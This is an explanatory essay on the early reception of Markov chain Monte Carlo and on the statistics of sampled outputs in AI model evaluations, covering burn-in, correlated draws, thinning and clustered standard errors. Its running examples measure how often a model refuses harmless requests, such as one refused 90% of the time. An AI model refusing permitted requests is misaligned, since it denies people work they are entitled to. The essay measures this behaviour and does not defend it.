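# Early objections to Markov chain Monte Carlo and the use of sampled outputs to estimate AI model behaviour

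## What a sampling estimate is, in Bayesian statistics and in model evaluation

A sampling estimate is an average over random draws, used to approximate a quantity that can't be computed exactly. Around 1990, Bayesian statisticians adopted one form of it, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which averages over a random sequence in which each draw depends on the one before. This dependence caused unease because correlated draws carry less information than independent ones, the result may reflect where the sequence started, and there is no simple formula for the error.

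People who test AI models also use sampling estimates. To learn how often a model refuses harmless requests, for example, they give it such requests many times and count the refusals. They too disagree about how far to trust the resulting percentage. Both fields average their draws in the same way but produce them quite differently, and this difference largely determines which of the old objections apply to the new practice.

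### Averages over random draws

The user usually wants to estimate an expectation, which is the average value of a function g(X) when X is drawn at random from a probability distribution. In model evaluation, X might be an answer to a prompt and g(X) its score, 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The expectation is then the probability of a refusal. The distribution the user wants to learn about is called the target distribution.

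The Monte Carlo method replaces the expectation with the mean of g over N draws from the target:

μ̂ = [g(X₁) + g(X₂) + … + g(X_N)] / N

Geyer writes in *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo* that the theory is "just elementary statistics" when the draws are independent. The typical error, called the Monte Carlo standard error, is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of g(X) and can be estimated from the same draws. If a behaviour appears in 10% of answers, σ is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so the typical error is 3 percentage points with 100 answers and 0.3 percentage points with 10,000. Under this square-root law, making an estimate ten times as accurate requires a hundred times as many draws.

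The law makes Monte Carlo poorly suited to estimates that need many decimal places. But the formula depends only on N and σ, so a target with a thousand dimensions needs no more draws than a target with one, provided σ is the same and someone can produce the draws.

### The posterior distribution

Producing them is the hard part in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution p(θ), which expresses what the analyst believes about some unknown parameters θ before seeing the data, and a likelihood p(y | θ), the probability of the data y if the parameters had the value θ. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior distribution, which expresses what to believe afterwards. Kass, Carlin and colleagues (1997), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo in Practice*, write it as

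p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

The numerator is easy to calculate for any given θ by multiplying the prior by the likelihood. The denominator is an integral over all possible values of θ. It can be solved by hand for certain pairs of prior and likelihood, and with one or two parameters a computer can approximate it by adding up values on a grid. But with twenty parameters and ten grid values for each, the grid has 10²⁰ points.

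Without the integral, the analyst still knows relative probabilities, for instance that one value of θ is three times as probable as another. But these don't by themselves provide a way to draw random values from the posterior, which the analyst needs. Kass and colleagues point out that nearly every summary of the posterior follows directly from a set of draws. For example, the mean of the draws estimates the posterior mean, and their central 95% estimates a posterior interval.

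### Building a chain with the right long-run distribution

MCMC produces draws from the posterior using only the relative heights of its density. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. A chain may have a stationary distribution, which means that if the current state follows that distribution, so does the next. The user constructs a chain whose stationary distribution is the posterior.

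Nicholas Metropolis and his co-workers at Los Alamos published the basic method in 1953, for simulating a liquid in equilibrium with its gas. From the current state x, the program proposes a new state y at random, using a rule that is as likely to propose y from x as x from y. It then computes the ratio h(y)/h(x), where h is the numerator in Bayes' rule. If the ratio is at least 1, the chain moves to y. If it is smaller, the chain moves to y with probability equal to the ratio; otherwise it stays at x, which counts again as the next draw. Converting h(y) and h(x) to true probabilities would mean dividing both by the same troublesome integral, so the integral cancels in the ratio. In 1970, W. K. Hastings extended the method to proposal rules without this symmetry by multiplying the ratio by the probability of proposing x from y divided by the probability of proposing y from x.

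To see why this works, suppose the current state already follows the target, and y is more probable than x. The chain is at x with a probability proportional to h(x), and every proposal of y is accepted, so moves from x to y occur in proportion to h(x). The chain is at y with a probability proportional to h(y), but only a fraction h(x)/h(y) of the proposals of x are accepted, so moves from y to x also occur in proportion to h(x). Moves in the two directions therefore balance for every pair of states, and each state's probability stays the same.

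The Gibbs sampler, the method through which most Bayesian statisticians first encountered MCMC, redraws one parameter at a time from that parameter's distribution given the data and the current values of all the others. Geyer shows that a Gibbs step is a Metropolis–Hastings step whose ratio always equals 1, so the sampler never rejects a draw. The analyst must be able to draw from each of those conditional distributions, which is possible for many standard models. Where it is not, Kass and colleagues recommend Metropolis–Hastings, which is more general but requires the user to choose a proposal rule.

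### An example with two states

Suppose the target distribution has two states, A and B, with weights 1 and 3, so their correct probabilities are 25% and 75%. The program uses only the weights. At each step it proposes the other state half the time and otherwise stays where it is.

From A, a proposal to move to B has the ratio 3/1, so the chain always accepts it, and the chance of moving from A to B is 1/2. From B, a proposal to move to A has the ratio 1/3, so the chain accepts it with probability 1/3, and the chance of moving is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The chance of staying at B is 5/6.

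If the chain is at A with probability 25% and at B with probability 75%, the flow from A to B is 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125. The flow from B to A is 0.75 × 1/6 = 0.125, so the probabilities stay at 25% and 75%.

A chain that would keep the right distribution still has to reach it first. A chain that starts at A has probability 0 of being at B, then 50% after one step, 66.7% after two and 72.2% after three. The distance from 75% shrinks to a third of its previous size at each step but never reaches zero, which is why many users discard the first part of a run as burn-in. More complicated chains also approach their target distribution, though perhaps very slowly, if they can reach every part of it and do not go round in a fixed cycle.

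Successive draws are also positively correlated. Two neighbouring draws are both B with probability 0.75 × 5/6 = 0.625, compared with 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 for independent draws. If B is scored as 1 and A as 0, the difference, 0.0625, is the covariance of neighbouring draws. Dividing it by the variance of a single draw, 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, gives a correlation of 1/3, so the chain needs more draws than independent sampling would for the same precision.

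This problem does not need MCMC, because adding 1 and 3 is enough to let us draw from the target directly. Geyer makes the general point that a user who could start the chain with a draw from its stationary distribution could make all the other draws the same way, without the chain. MCMC is meant for problems where the user cannot make even one such draw.

### How a language model produces an answer

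A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes how a program turns these probabilities into text. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special end token.

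A setting called temperature, τ, controls how randomly the program picks each token. The program divides the model's raw scores by τ before converting them to probabilities. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 75% and 25% at τ = 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, so the probabilities become 90% and 10%. As τ approaches zero, the probability of picking the most probable token approaches 100%.

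Lowering the temperature τ to get steadier results changes what is being measured. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The model's expected score is 2/3 at τ = 1 and 3/4 at τ = 0. An evaluator who wants to measure the model as people use it should test it at the temperature they use.

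At any fixed setting above zero, this loop samples exactly from the distribution of complete answers given the prompt. This works because the loop picks tokens one after another, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) states this result. Tokens within one answer depend heavily on each other, but the unit of sampling is the answer, and if the program starts again from the same prompt, the second answer is independent of the first. Such independence is unusual. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) contrasts it with experiments on people, who cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts when a researcher repeats a question.

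### Prompts, answers and scores

A model evaluation runs an AI model on chosen prompts or tasks and scores what it does. The evaluator usually takes n prompts and draws m answers to each. A scorer then marks every answer. It may compare the answer with a known solution, or it may be a language model applying written criteria, in which case the marking can add randomness. The standard output is a table with a row for each answer. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, builds a statistical library around such a table, with a column that numbers repeated answers to the same item. The scores are averaged first over the repeated answers to each prompt and then over prompts, which is the default in the software described in the UK government's *Best Practices for Evaluations*.

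The two numbers, n and m, do different work. Let xᵢ be the model's expected score on prompt i, which for a yes-or-no behaviour is the probability of that behaviour. One observed score equals xᵢ plus noise from the particular answer drawn. If the prompts are themselves independent random draws from a wider population, Miller's formula for the variance of the overall average is

[Var(x) + (average noise variance) / m] / n

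Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term. In Miller's worked example, the xᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average noise variance is 1/6. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. With 100 prompts, the standard error falls from 5 percentage points at m = 1 to about 3.5 at m = 4, and levels off near 2.9 as m grows.

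That floor exists because the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the questions tested. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the larger population of similar questions. Repeated answers alone can push the error towards zero only for benchmark accuracy, where Var(x) drops out of the formula. For generalized accuracy, the formula assumes that the prompts represent the larger population.

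In MCMC the data y stay fixed, and Monte Carlo error comes only from the computation. Geyer therefore insists on a separate vocabulary, to avoid confusing the number of draws with the number of data points. A model evaluation reports both kinds of number. The m answers are Monte Carlo draws, while the n prompts are more like survey respondents.

Many evaluations now test agents rather than single answers. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, defines an AI agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously, using tools such as a web browser or a code executor and making decisions in a loop. A program called a scaffold manages the calls to the model, and the record of a run is called a transcript. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, treats a single generation and a full agent run as versions of the same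 component. They are also alike statistically, since a complete run, with all its dependent steps, yields one score and counts as one draw. Repeated runs are independent if each starts from a fresh copy of the same environment.

### Two kinds of target

MCMC produces samples whose distribution approaches a target that researchers can write down but can't draw from directly. Separate generations from a fixed model are exact, independent draws given the prompt, but nobody has written down their distribution in a usable form.

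The model does define its distribution, but not always in a usable form. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can multiply them to find the probability of one particular answer. The probability of a refusal, however, is a sum over every text that would count as a refusal. Baptista and colleagues put a typical vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens and a text of several paragraphs on the order of a hundred tokens, which makes some 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts. When a multiple-choice question calls for a single-token answer, Miller advises reading off the probability of the correct token, which removes the answer noise entirely. This method no longer works if the model reasons at length before answering.

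A user of the same language model can also be in the statistician's position. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) wanted to sample answers from a sharpened distribution, in which the probability of each complete answer is raised to a power α greater than 1 and then rescaled. Lowering the temperature gives a different distribution, as an example adapted from theirs shows. Suppose the possible two-token answers are ab, ba and bb, with weights 8, 5 and 5. Squaring the weights of whole answers favours a as the first token, by 64 to 50. Halving the temperature instead squares the total weight of each first token, which is 8 for a and 10 for b, and so favours b by 100 to 64. The sharpened distribution is easy to write down, but its rescaling constant is a sum over all possible texts, so Karan and Du used Metropolis–Hastings. Their program regenerates an answer from a random point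 onwards, then accepts or rejects the new version.

They reported large gains on reasoning tests, close to those from further training and sometimes better. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that such chains mix slowly, and that changing α had little effect on the samplers it examined. It concludes that the gains cannot be attributed to the sharpened distribution. A method may therefore improve answers without sampling from its stated target. Ordinary evaluations avoid this problem because they sample directly from the unmodified model.

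The evaluator needs the model to stay fixed. NAAIMES warns that companies serving the same underlying model may deliver materially different capabilities, and that a provider can change its configuration in ways that barely show in average scores. Even at temperature zero, outputs can vary because of how the provider groups requests for processing. The evaluator may therefore have to record the provider, version and settings to know which distribution the outputs were drawn from.

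## How Bayesian statisticians received Markov chain Monte Carlo

Physicists published the Metropolis algorithm in 1953, but most statisticians took no notice of MCMC until about 1990. Within a few years it had become their main tool for Bayesian computation. "Early resistance" could refer to the long delay or to the arguments that came with the rapid uptake. The two should be treated separately, because statisticians who had not considered using MCMC were not resisting it.

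### The long delay

The Los Alamos team could do only short runs. Robert and Casella (2011) report in *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* that it discarded 16 steps as burn-in and kept between 48 and 64, which took four to five hours of computing.

Some statisticians knew about the method early but treated it as part of physics. J. M. Hammersley and D. C. Handscomb's 1964 textbook on Monte Carlo covered it in the chapter on statistical mechanics instead of the one on general principles. Hastings presented it to statisticians in 1970 as a general way to sample from high-dimensional distributions and commented on how to assess the error. Three years later his student P. H. Peskun proved that the Metropolis acceptance rule gave more precise averages than its main competitor. By Robert and Casella's account, the subject then lay dormant in statistics for about ten years. Hitchcock notes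 in *A History of the Metropolis-Hastings Algorithm* (2003) that the 1982 edition of the *Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences* had no entry for Metropolis, Hastings or Markov chain Monte Carlo.

Julian Besag, who supplied much of the theory behind the Gibbs sampler, underrated the technique in 1975, when he wrote that it was "unlikely to be particularly helpful in many other than binary situations".

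Robert and Casella suggest several reasons for the delay, among them weak computers, unfamiliarity with Markov chains and "hesitation to trust in the practicality of the method". The statistician Robert Kass attributed the delay mainly to computers. Kass wrote in a 1997 book review, quoted by Hitchcock, that by the early 1990s many researchers could run MCMC on their desktops for interesting problems.

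Tanner and Wong (2010), in *From EM to Data Augmentation*, argue that Bayesian statisticians were slow to adopt Markov chain Monte Carlo because of the form of their problems, not because of hardware or unfamiliar theory. They point out that by 1987, academics at research universities had essentially free use of departmental workstations and could leave a job running overnight. Statistics departments had also routinely required doctoral students to take a course on random processes since the mid-1970s. Yet the leading Bayesians were still working on other methods. Physicists simulated huge numbers of identical particles that all obeyed one law, and a typical statistical model looks nothing like that. Statisticians first had to learn to add unobserved variables to a model so that each step of the chain became easy to draw.

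Tanner and Wong have a stake in this explanation, since they introduced such variables in a 1987 paper. But their point about hardware is good and compatible with Kass's. The workstations of the 1980s were adequate for a few pioneers, and cheap desktop machines later let everyone else follow quickly.

Tanner and Wong's survey of the literature also shows that MCMC received little attention just before it became popular. The Valencia meeting on Bayesian statistics in June 1987 had 31 invited papers and 33 contributed ones, and almost all of them used other computational techniques. The exception was a paper on image analysis by Stuart Geman, who had introduced the Gibbs sampler with Donald Geman in 1984. He explained the idea clearly but conceded that it was difficult to find approaches "as computationally expensive as ours". Tanner and Wong found no sign in the printed discussion that anyone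 saw a use for the method in ordinary statistical models.

Tanner and Wong's 1987 paper came closer. In the discussion published with it, Carl Morris wrote out what we would now call a Gibbs sampler for a three-level model, though Robert and Casella say Morris still worried about how much computing so many repeated draws would take. They think the paper had limited impact because the name "data augmentation" made the method look like a technique for missing data, and because the demanding mathematics may have put readers off.

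### The rapid uptake

In June 1989 the British statistician Adrian Smith presented the general form of the Gibbs sampler at a workshop in Sherbrooke, Quebec. Robert and Casella were in the audience and remember a shock at how widely the method applied. The following year Alan Gelfand and Smith published the paper that both histories treat as the turning point. It applied the sampler to many standard statistical models and showed how easy it was to use.

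Gelfand, Smith and Prem Goel then organised a three-day workshop at Ohio State University in February 1991. Its programme, which Robert and Casella reprint, lists 25 talks and a closing panel. Speakers applied the new methods to the progression of HIV infection, archaeology and gene mapping. In the opening session, four researchers who were helping to develop the method addressed technical worries about it. Nick Polson spoke about how fast the Gibbs sampler converges, and Wing-Hung Wong, Augustin Kong and Jun Liu spoke about the correlation structure of its draws.

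In London, the Royal Statistical Society devoted a meeting to MCMC. Robert and Casella date it to May 1992 and count 49 pages of printed discussion. Gareth Roberts, who wrote one of the papers with Smith, says in *Milestones in Computational Statistics lecture* (2023) that such discussions usually run to three to five pages. He recalls, however, that the meeting was planned for early 1993, and explains that the society invited four papers but printed three because two of them merged.

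Peter Clifford, who opened the discussion, suggested that people might remember the meeting as the "afternoon of the 11 Bayesians". He joked that Bayesians used to be recognisable by their habit of meeting in isolated parts of Spain. Gelman and Rubin (1993), in *Discussion on Gibbs Sampler and Other MCMC Methods*, congratulated the speakers and proposed another variant of the algorithm. Donald Geman remarked that people now spoke of MCMC "revolutionizing" Bayesian statistics, and that the papers supported this claim. Another contributor had compared several samplers on an IBM PC with an 80286 processor, running up to 500 chains in parallel. This is good evidence for Kass's point about desktops.

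A 1991 discussion has a similar tone. In the *Discussion of the Paper by Besag, York and Mollie*, which responded to a paper on Bayesian image restoration by Besag, Jeremy York and Annie Mollié, a contributor reported that image researchers at Bristol were already making "much use" of Markov chain simulation. The contributor complained that the paper's abstract made the computations sound too hard for workstations of the time. The Bristol group generally preferred the Metropolis method to the Gibbs sampler because each pass through the image took less time.

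By 1992 there was demand for tutorials. Casella and George's *Explaining the Gibbs Sampler* described the method as "increasingly popular" but warned that the properties of such algorithms are not always obvious. Robert and Casella recall that the tutorial was first titled "Gibbs for Kids", until a referee objected. Dan Gianola, an animal breeder who liked that title, gave a talk in 1993 called "Gibbs for Pigs".

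Software brought in people who did not want to write their own samplers. A group in Britain presented BUGS (Bayesian inference Using Gibbs Sampling) in 1991. The user describes a model in a simple language, and the program constructs the chain. In the roundtable that Kass chaired in 1996, the biostatistician Bradley Carlin recalled that early versions were fairly buggy and handled mostly "toy" problems, but by then he was using BUGS in his own research papers. The package came with a book of worked examples, and Carlin expected users to find the example closest to their problem, copy it and modify it. Kass and colleagues also record that Andrew Gelman liked the project but had always found it easier to write his own programs.

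### Why the method won

MCMC spread because it made difficult models easy to fit. A simple example from Gelfand and Smith's paper is the random effects model, which describes measurements that fall into groups. Suppose that a researcher has test scores for four pupils in each of 50 schools. The model is

Yᵢⱼ = θᵢ + εᵢⱼ, with θᵢ ~ N(μ, σ_θ²) and εᵢⱼ ~ N(0, σ_ε²)

Here Yᵢⱼ is the score of pupil j in school i, θᵢ is the school's underlying average, and μ is the average over all schools. N(μ, σ_θ²) is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ_θ², so σ_θ² measures how much schools differ, and σ_ε² measures how much pupils within a school differ. The 53 unknowns are the 50 school averages, μ and the two variances. Robert and Casella call estimating the variances a "nightmare" for a Bayesian of the time, because the integrals were intractable.

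The Gibbs sampler never has to calculate those integrals. If μ and both variances were known, the posterior distribution of θᵢ would be a normal distribution with mean

(J ȳᵢ/σ_ε² + μ/σ_θ²) / (J/σ_ε² + 1/σ_θ²)

where J is the number of pupils and ȳᵢ is their average score. This is a weighted average of the school's own result and the overall mean. With J = 4, σ_ε² = 100 and σ_θ² = 25, both weights are 0.04, so the estimate lies halfway between the two. The variance of θᵢ is 1/(0.04 + 0.04) = 12.5.

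The program draws a value for each school from such a distribution. It then treats these 50 values as known and draws μ and the two variances, which also have simple distributions under the usual priors. Repeating the cycle produces the chain. Adding variation between school districts requires only a few more easy draws per cycle. For comparison, Tanner and Wong note that in 1985 Smith's own group reported success with numerical integration on problems of up to six dimensions.

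The researcher can also use the same draws to answer questions thought of later. For instance, the probability that a particular school has the highest average is estimated by the share of draws in which it ranks first. Gelfand, Smith and two co-authors called this a "hidden" efficiency in 1990, because the more sophisticated alternatives often needed substantial new work whenever the question changed. Smith added in 1991 that the analyst no longer needed a sophisticated understanding of numerical methods.

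Robert and Casella write that very hard computational problems "cracked open like eggs", and they describe a large number of papers on models that nobody had been able to fit before. Correlated draws were useful to statisticians with such models because the alternative was to have no draws.

### What the critics criticised

Some Bayesians rejected Monte Carlo outright, but their objection was to random sampling itself and so applied to independent draws as much as to Markov chains. Tanner and Wong report that "more dogmatic Bayesians" of the 1980s considered Monte Carlo contrary to Bayesian principles, and Anthony O'Hagan published a 1987 paper titled "Monte Carlo is fundamentally unsound".

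Tanner and Wong, Robert and Casella, and Hitchcock name no statistician who refused to use MCMC because its draws are correlated, it needs burn-in or it has no simple variance formula. MCMC's advocates raised these points themselves. Gelman and Donald Rubin wrote in a draft, which Gelman posted in 2012 as *The first version of my inference from iterative simulation using parallel sequences*, that the draws are not independent and carry less information than an independent sample of the same length. They concluded that a long enough chain would work just as well.

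In *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Geyer (1992) wrote, "Despite recent advances in its theory, the practice has remained controversial." He was referring to the conflicting advice users were getting on elementary matters, above all on whether to run one long chain or several shorter ones, though the sentence alone seems to suggest resistance to the method. He was confident in the method itself. He accepted that dependence makes larger samples necessary, but wrote that MCMC "can always be made to work", while independent sampling is impossible for most complex problems. On the missing error formula, he pointed to a huge literature on estimating the variance of correlated sequences, and noted that Hastings had discussed the matter in 1970.

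Geyer's main opponents were Gelman and Rubin, who favoured several chains. In *A tale of two discussion papers*, Gelman (2013) recalls presenting their approach at a conference where dozens of people asked for copies and Geyer tried to "shoot down" the idea. Looking back, he thinks they were arguing past each other. Geyer was solving large problems one at a time and could study each chain closely, while Gelman wanted to fit many small and medium-sized models quickly and needed a check he could apply routinely. The dispute was about how to use MCMC rather than whether to use it, but Gelman regretted that it made his and Rubin's new method seem controversial.

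The same kind of argument took place at the next Valencia meeting, where the economist John Geweke proposed a way to judge convergence and accuracy from a single chain. In the printed discussion, Gelman and Rubin (1992) replied that single-chain methods are generally unreliable. Polson and Roberts added that Geweke's check could wrongly report convergence if the chain started near the right answer. According to Geweke's reply, J. C. Naylor, who had developed a rival technique of numerical integration with Smith, found it unsatisfactory to need a separate check for every quantity of interest. Geweke agreed. He compared the situation to using large-sample approximations, where theory gives general guidance and the user has to hope that the conditions hold in the case at hand.

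Other critics warned users against careless use of the method. In *A Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler Provides a False Sense of Security*, Gelman and Rubin (1991) say that the Gibbs sampler can be very useful, but that naive use can give "falsely precise" answers. Their concern was justified, because the method's ease of use made new mistakes possible. Robert and Casella describe users who wrote down plausible conditional distributions that belonged to no joint distribution, so the Gibbs chain had nothing to converge to.

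Experts could make this mistake too. In a note added to his 1992 paper just before printing, Geyer admitted that he had used the wrong prior when he reran Gelman and Rubin's example. With that prior, the posterior could not be scaled to add up to 1, so the chain had no stationary distribution, but a run of a million steps had not revealed this.

### The 1996 roundtable

MCMC was becoming standard by August 1996, when Kass chaired a panel on it at the Joint Statistical Meetings in Chicago. The edited discussion came out in 1998. All three panellists, Carlin, Gelman and Radford Neal, used MCMC in their research, but they disagreed about how far a newcomer should trust it.

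Kass asked them to name types of model for which standard software was very likely to give reliable answers. Gelman suggested hierarchical regression models, which treat groups much as the school example does. Neal wanted to "inject a bit of doubt", and said that even a simple random effects model can have a posterior with several separate peaks, and that a model that has worked before may work much less well on a new dataset. He knew of no good demonstration that any MCMC method was reliable for a whole class of models. But he did not think this was peculiar to MCMC, since maximum likelihood, the standard non-Bayesian method, can also miss peaks. Kass replied that this would not satisfy a novice.

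He later rephrased the question, asking how much more you worry if a standard model appears to have converged. "Not much more," said Carlin, provided the results looked reasonable. In his experience, most of the "horror stories" came from authors who had not run even one extra chain, or who had picked distributions that were certain to cause trouble. Gelman agreed. Neal had said earlier that perhaps the most worrying aspect of MCMC was that a chain can converge poorly without showing any sign of it.

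Their experience partly explains the difference. Neal worked with neural networks and mixture models, whose posteriors are often difficult, and Gelman suggested that this made him the sceptic. Carlin and Neal disagreed less than it seems, because Carlin was talking about checked runs of common models and Neal about what a check can establish in general.

Gelman was more concerned that users were cautious about the wrong things. He complained that they spent a lot of time and ingenuity on autocorrelations and then never checked whether their model fitted the data. He did not calculate Monte Carlo standard errors in his own Bayesian analyses, and Carlin objected to that. Carlin also regretted that older numerical methods were "almost forgotten in the recent rush to MCMC", although they could be more efficient for small problems and useful for checking results.

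### How far "early resistance" is a fair description

O'Hagan and the stricter Bayesians of the 1980s objected to Monte Carlo in general, but "early objections" is a poor description of how MCMC itself was received. Before 1990, most statisticians ignored it, and a few people who knew the method doubted that it would be useful or computationally feasible. After 1990, its critics were users who wanted others to run it better.

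This verdict is somewhat uncertain because the surviving evidence favours enthusiasts, who organised the meetings and later wrote the histories. Statisticians who distrusted correlated draws and quietly kept using other methods would have left little trace in printed discussions. Robert and Casella may have meant such people when they wrote of hesitation, but the doubt they quote is from Besag, who had helped to create the method he was questioning.

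Even so, the history gives little support to the idea that sceptics rejected sampled estimates and were then proved wrong, so an evaluator of AI models who answered critics with that story would be using a weak precedent. The success of MCMC also does not show that the technical criticisms were mistaken, since the people who made them mostly kept using the method and tried to reduce the problems they had found. Some of those problems were hard to solve. In his 2023 lecture, Roberts listed three decades of advances in theory, algorithms and software, but his entry for output analysis, the task of judging a chain from its draws, was "little has changed".

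## Correlated samples

Correlation between successive draws of a Markov chain usually reduces the information they provide, and an exact formula gives the loss. A closely related formula applies to model evaluations, where evaluators often draw many answers to the same prompt.

### The variance of a correlated average

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. Independent draws have no covariance, which is why their average has the simple variance σ²/N. In a chain that has reached its stationary distribution, the covariance of two draws depends only on how many steps apart they are. Let γₖ be the covariance of g(X) for draws k steps apart, and γ₀ the variance of a single draw. A long run of N draws contains almost N pairs at each short distance, so the variance of the average is approximately

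(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + 2γ₃ + …) / N

The sum in brackets is the asymptotic variance. It replaces σ² in the formula for independent draws, and Geyer notes that under mild conditions it is the same wherever the chain starts.

Dividing each covariance by γ₀ gives the autocorrelation ρₖ. The effective sample size, N_eff, is the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise average, so γ₀/N_eff must equal the variance above. Solving for N_eff gives

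N_eff = N / (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …)

In the two-state chain described earlier, the correlation is 1/3 between neighbouring draws, 1/9 at two steps, 1/27 at three and so on. These add up to 1/2, so the denominator is 2 and each draw is worth half an independent one.

Geyer works through a chain with much stronger correlation, in which each value is 0.99 times the previous value plus fresh random noise. The correlation between draws k steps apart is 0.99ᵏ. These correlations add up to 99, so the denominator is 1 + 2 × 99 = 199, and 10,000 draws are about as informative as 50 independent ones. The standard error is 14% of the target's standard deviation. Treating the draws as independent would give a standard error of 1%, which would actually take about two million draws to achieve.

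For chains of this kind the denominator equals (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring samples. It rises from 19 at ρ = 0.9 to 1,999 at ρ = 0.999. Geyer stresses that a user with a real problem does not know this number in advance and has to estimate it from the run.

### Less precise but not wrong

Correlation between draws does not bias the average if every draw has the target distribution, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms depend on each other. The square-root law also still holds, so running Geyer's chain four times as long gives about 200 effective draws instead of 50 and halves the error.

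Ignoring the correlation makes the error bar too narrow. In Geyer's example, a 95% confidence interval calculated as if the draws were independent would contain the true value only about 11% of the time.

Negative correlation can make an estimate more precise, because neighbouring draws tend to fall on opposite sides of the mean and their errors partly cancel. With ρ = −0.5 the denominator is 1/3, so a sample is as precise as an independent one three times its size. Geyer's 1992 paper mentions samplers that Green and Han designed to exploit this effect.

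### Keeping every k-th draw

One remedy is thinning, which means keeping only every k-th draw. The remaining draws are less correlated, but there are fewer of them. Geyer proved in 1992 that thinning always makes estimates worse if using a draw takes no computation. The theorem covers reversible chains, such as those the Metropolis method produces, in which moves between any two states are equally common in both directions in the long run.

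Geyer wrote that "one doesn't get a better answer by throwing away data." Keeping every 100th of the sticky chain's 10,000 draws, for example, leaves 100 draws with a neighbour correlation of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. They are worth 46 independent draws, compared with 50 for the full run. Keeping every 500th leaves 20 almost independent draws but loses more than half of the information.

Geyer also pointed out that using a draw always takes some computation. A physicist may be able to move a set of particles quickly but then need a long calculation to find the smallest distance between any two of them. Thinning avoids some of these calculations, which leaves time to run the chain for longer. Owen (2015), in *Statistically efficient thinning of a Markov chain sampler*, worked out when this is worthwhile. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.99 and using a draw takes as long as one step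 of the chain, the best choice is to use every 39th draw, which makes the computation almost twice as efficient. At the same correlation, if using a draw takes a hundredth as long as a step, the best choice is every 8th, but the gain is only about 1%.

Owen argued against later authors who had turned Geyer's theorem into a general rule against thinning. Limited storage used to be another reason to thin, but modern computers can often handle the full chain, according to the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025).

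### Answers to the same prompt

Separate answers to one prompt are independent draws, but they become correlated when the evaluator wants to generalise to other prompts, because the prompt is then random too. Suppose a model refuses a harmless question about kitchen knives 90% of the time and a question about gardening 2% of the time. If an evaluator picks one of these questions at random and the first answer is a refusal, the question is probably the one about knives, so the second answer will probably be a refusal too. The answers are correlated because they share a prompt, even though the first doesn't influence the second.

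As before, let xᵢ be the model's expected score on prompt i. The covariance of two answers to the same randomly chosen prompt is Var(x), so their correlation is

r = Var(x) / [Var(x) + average noise variance]

Statisticians call r the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if the model behaves the same way on every prompt, and 1 if every answer to a given prompt gets the same score.

Survey researchers met this problem long before anyone evaluated language models. If they interview ten people in each of a few neighbourhoods, the neighbours resemble each other. Leslie Kish defined the design effect in 1965 as the variance under the actual design divided by the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to AI models that classify several texts by the same person. With m answers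 to each prompt,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

This follows from the earlier variance formula, [Var(x) + (average noise variance)/m]/n. If S² is the total variance of one answer, then Var(x) is rS² and the average noise variance is (1 − r)S². Substituting these gives S²/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)r], which is the variance for nm independent answers multiplied by the design effect.

The formula resembles the one for a chain. In a chain, however, the correlation fades with distance, so a long enough run contains many nearly independent stretches. With repeated answers to the same prompt, the first is as strongly correlated with the hundredth as with the second. Thinning the answers would therefore leave r unchanged, and sampling more of them can raise the effective sample size only up to n/r.

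### An example with 200 prompts

Suppose an evaluator samples 10 answers to each of 200 prompts and finds a behaviour in 30% of the 2,000 answers. The within-prompt correlation is 0.6. One answer has variance 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The naive standard error, which treats all 2,000 answers as independent, is √(0.21/2,000), or 1.0 percentage points. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the clustered standard error is √6.4 times as large, or 2.6 points. The 2,000 answers give about the same precision as 312 independent ones.

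The clustered figure applies to the behaviour's rate across the population of prompts from which these 200 came. For the rate on these 200 prompts alone, only the noise variance counts, which is 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.084, so the standard error is √(0.084/2,000), or 0.65 percentage points.

The naive figure is therefore too small for the population and too large for the fixed set. It would be correct for the population if the evaluator had drawn a new prompt for each of the 2,000 answers.

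The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, for other ways of arranging the same evaluation.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Naive | Clustered, for the population | For these prompts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.65 |
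| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

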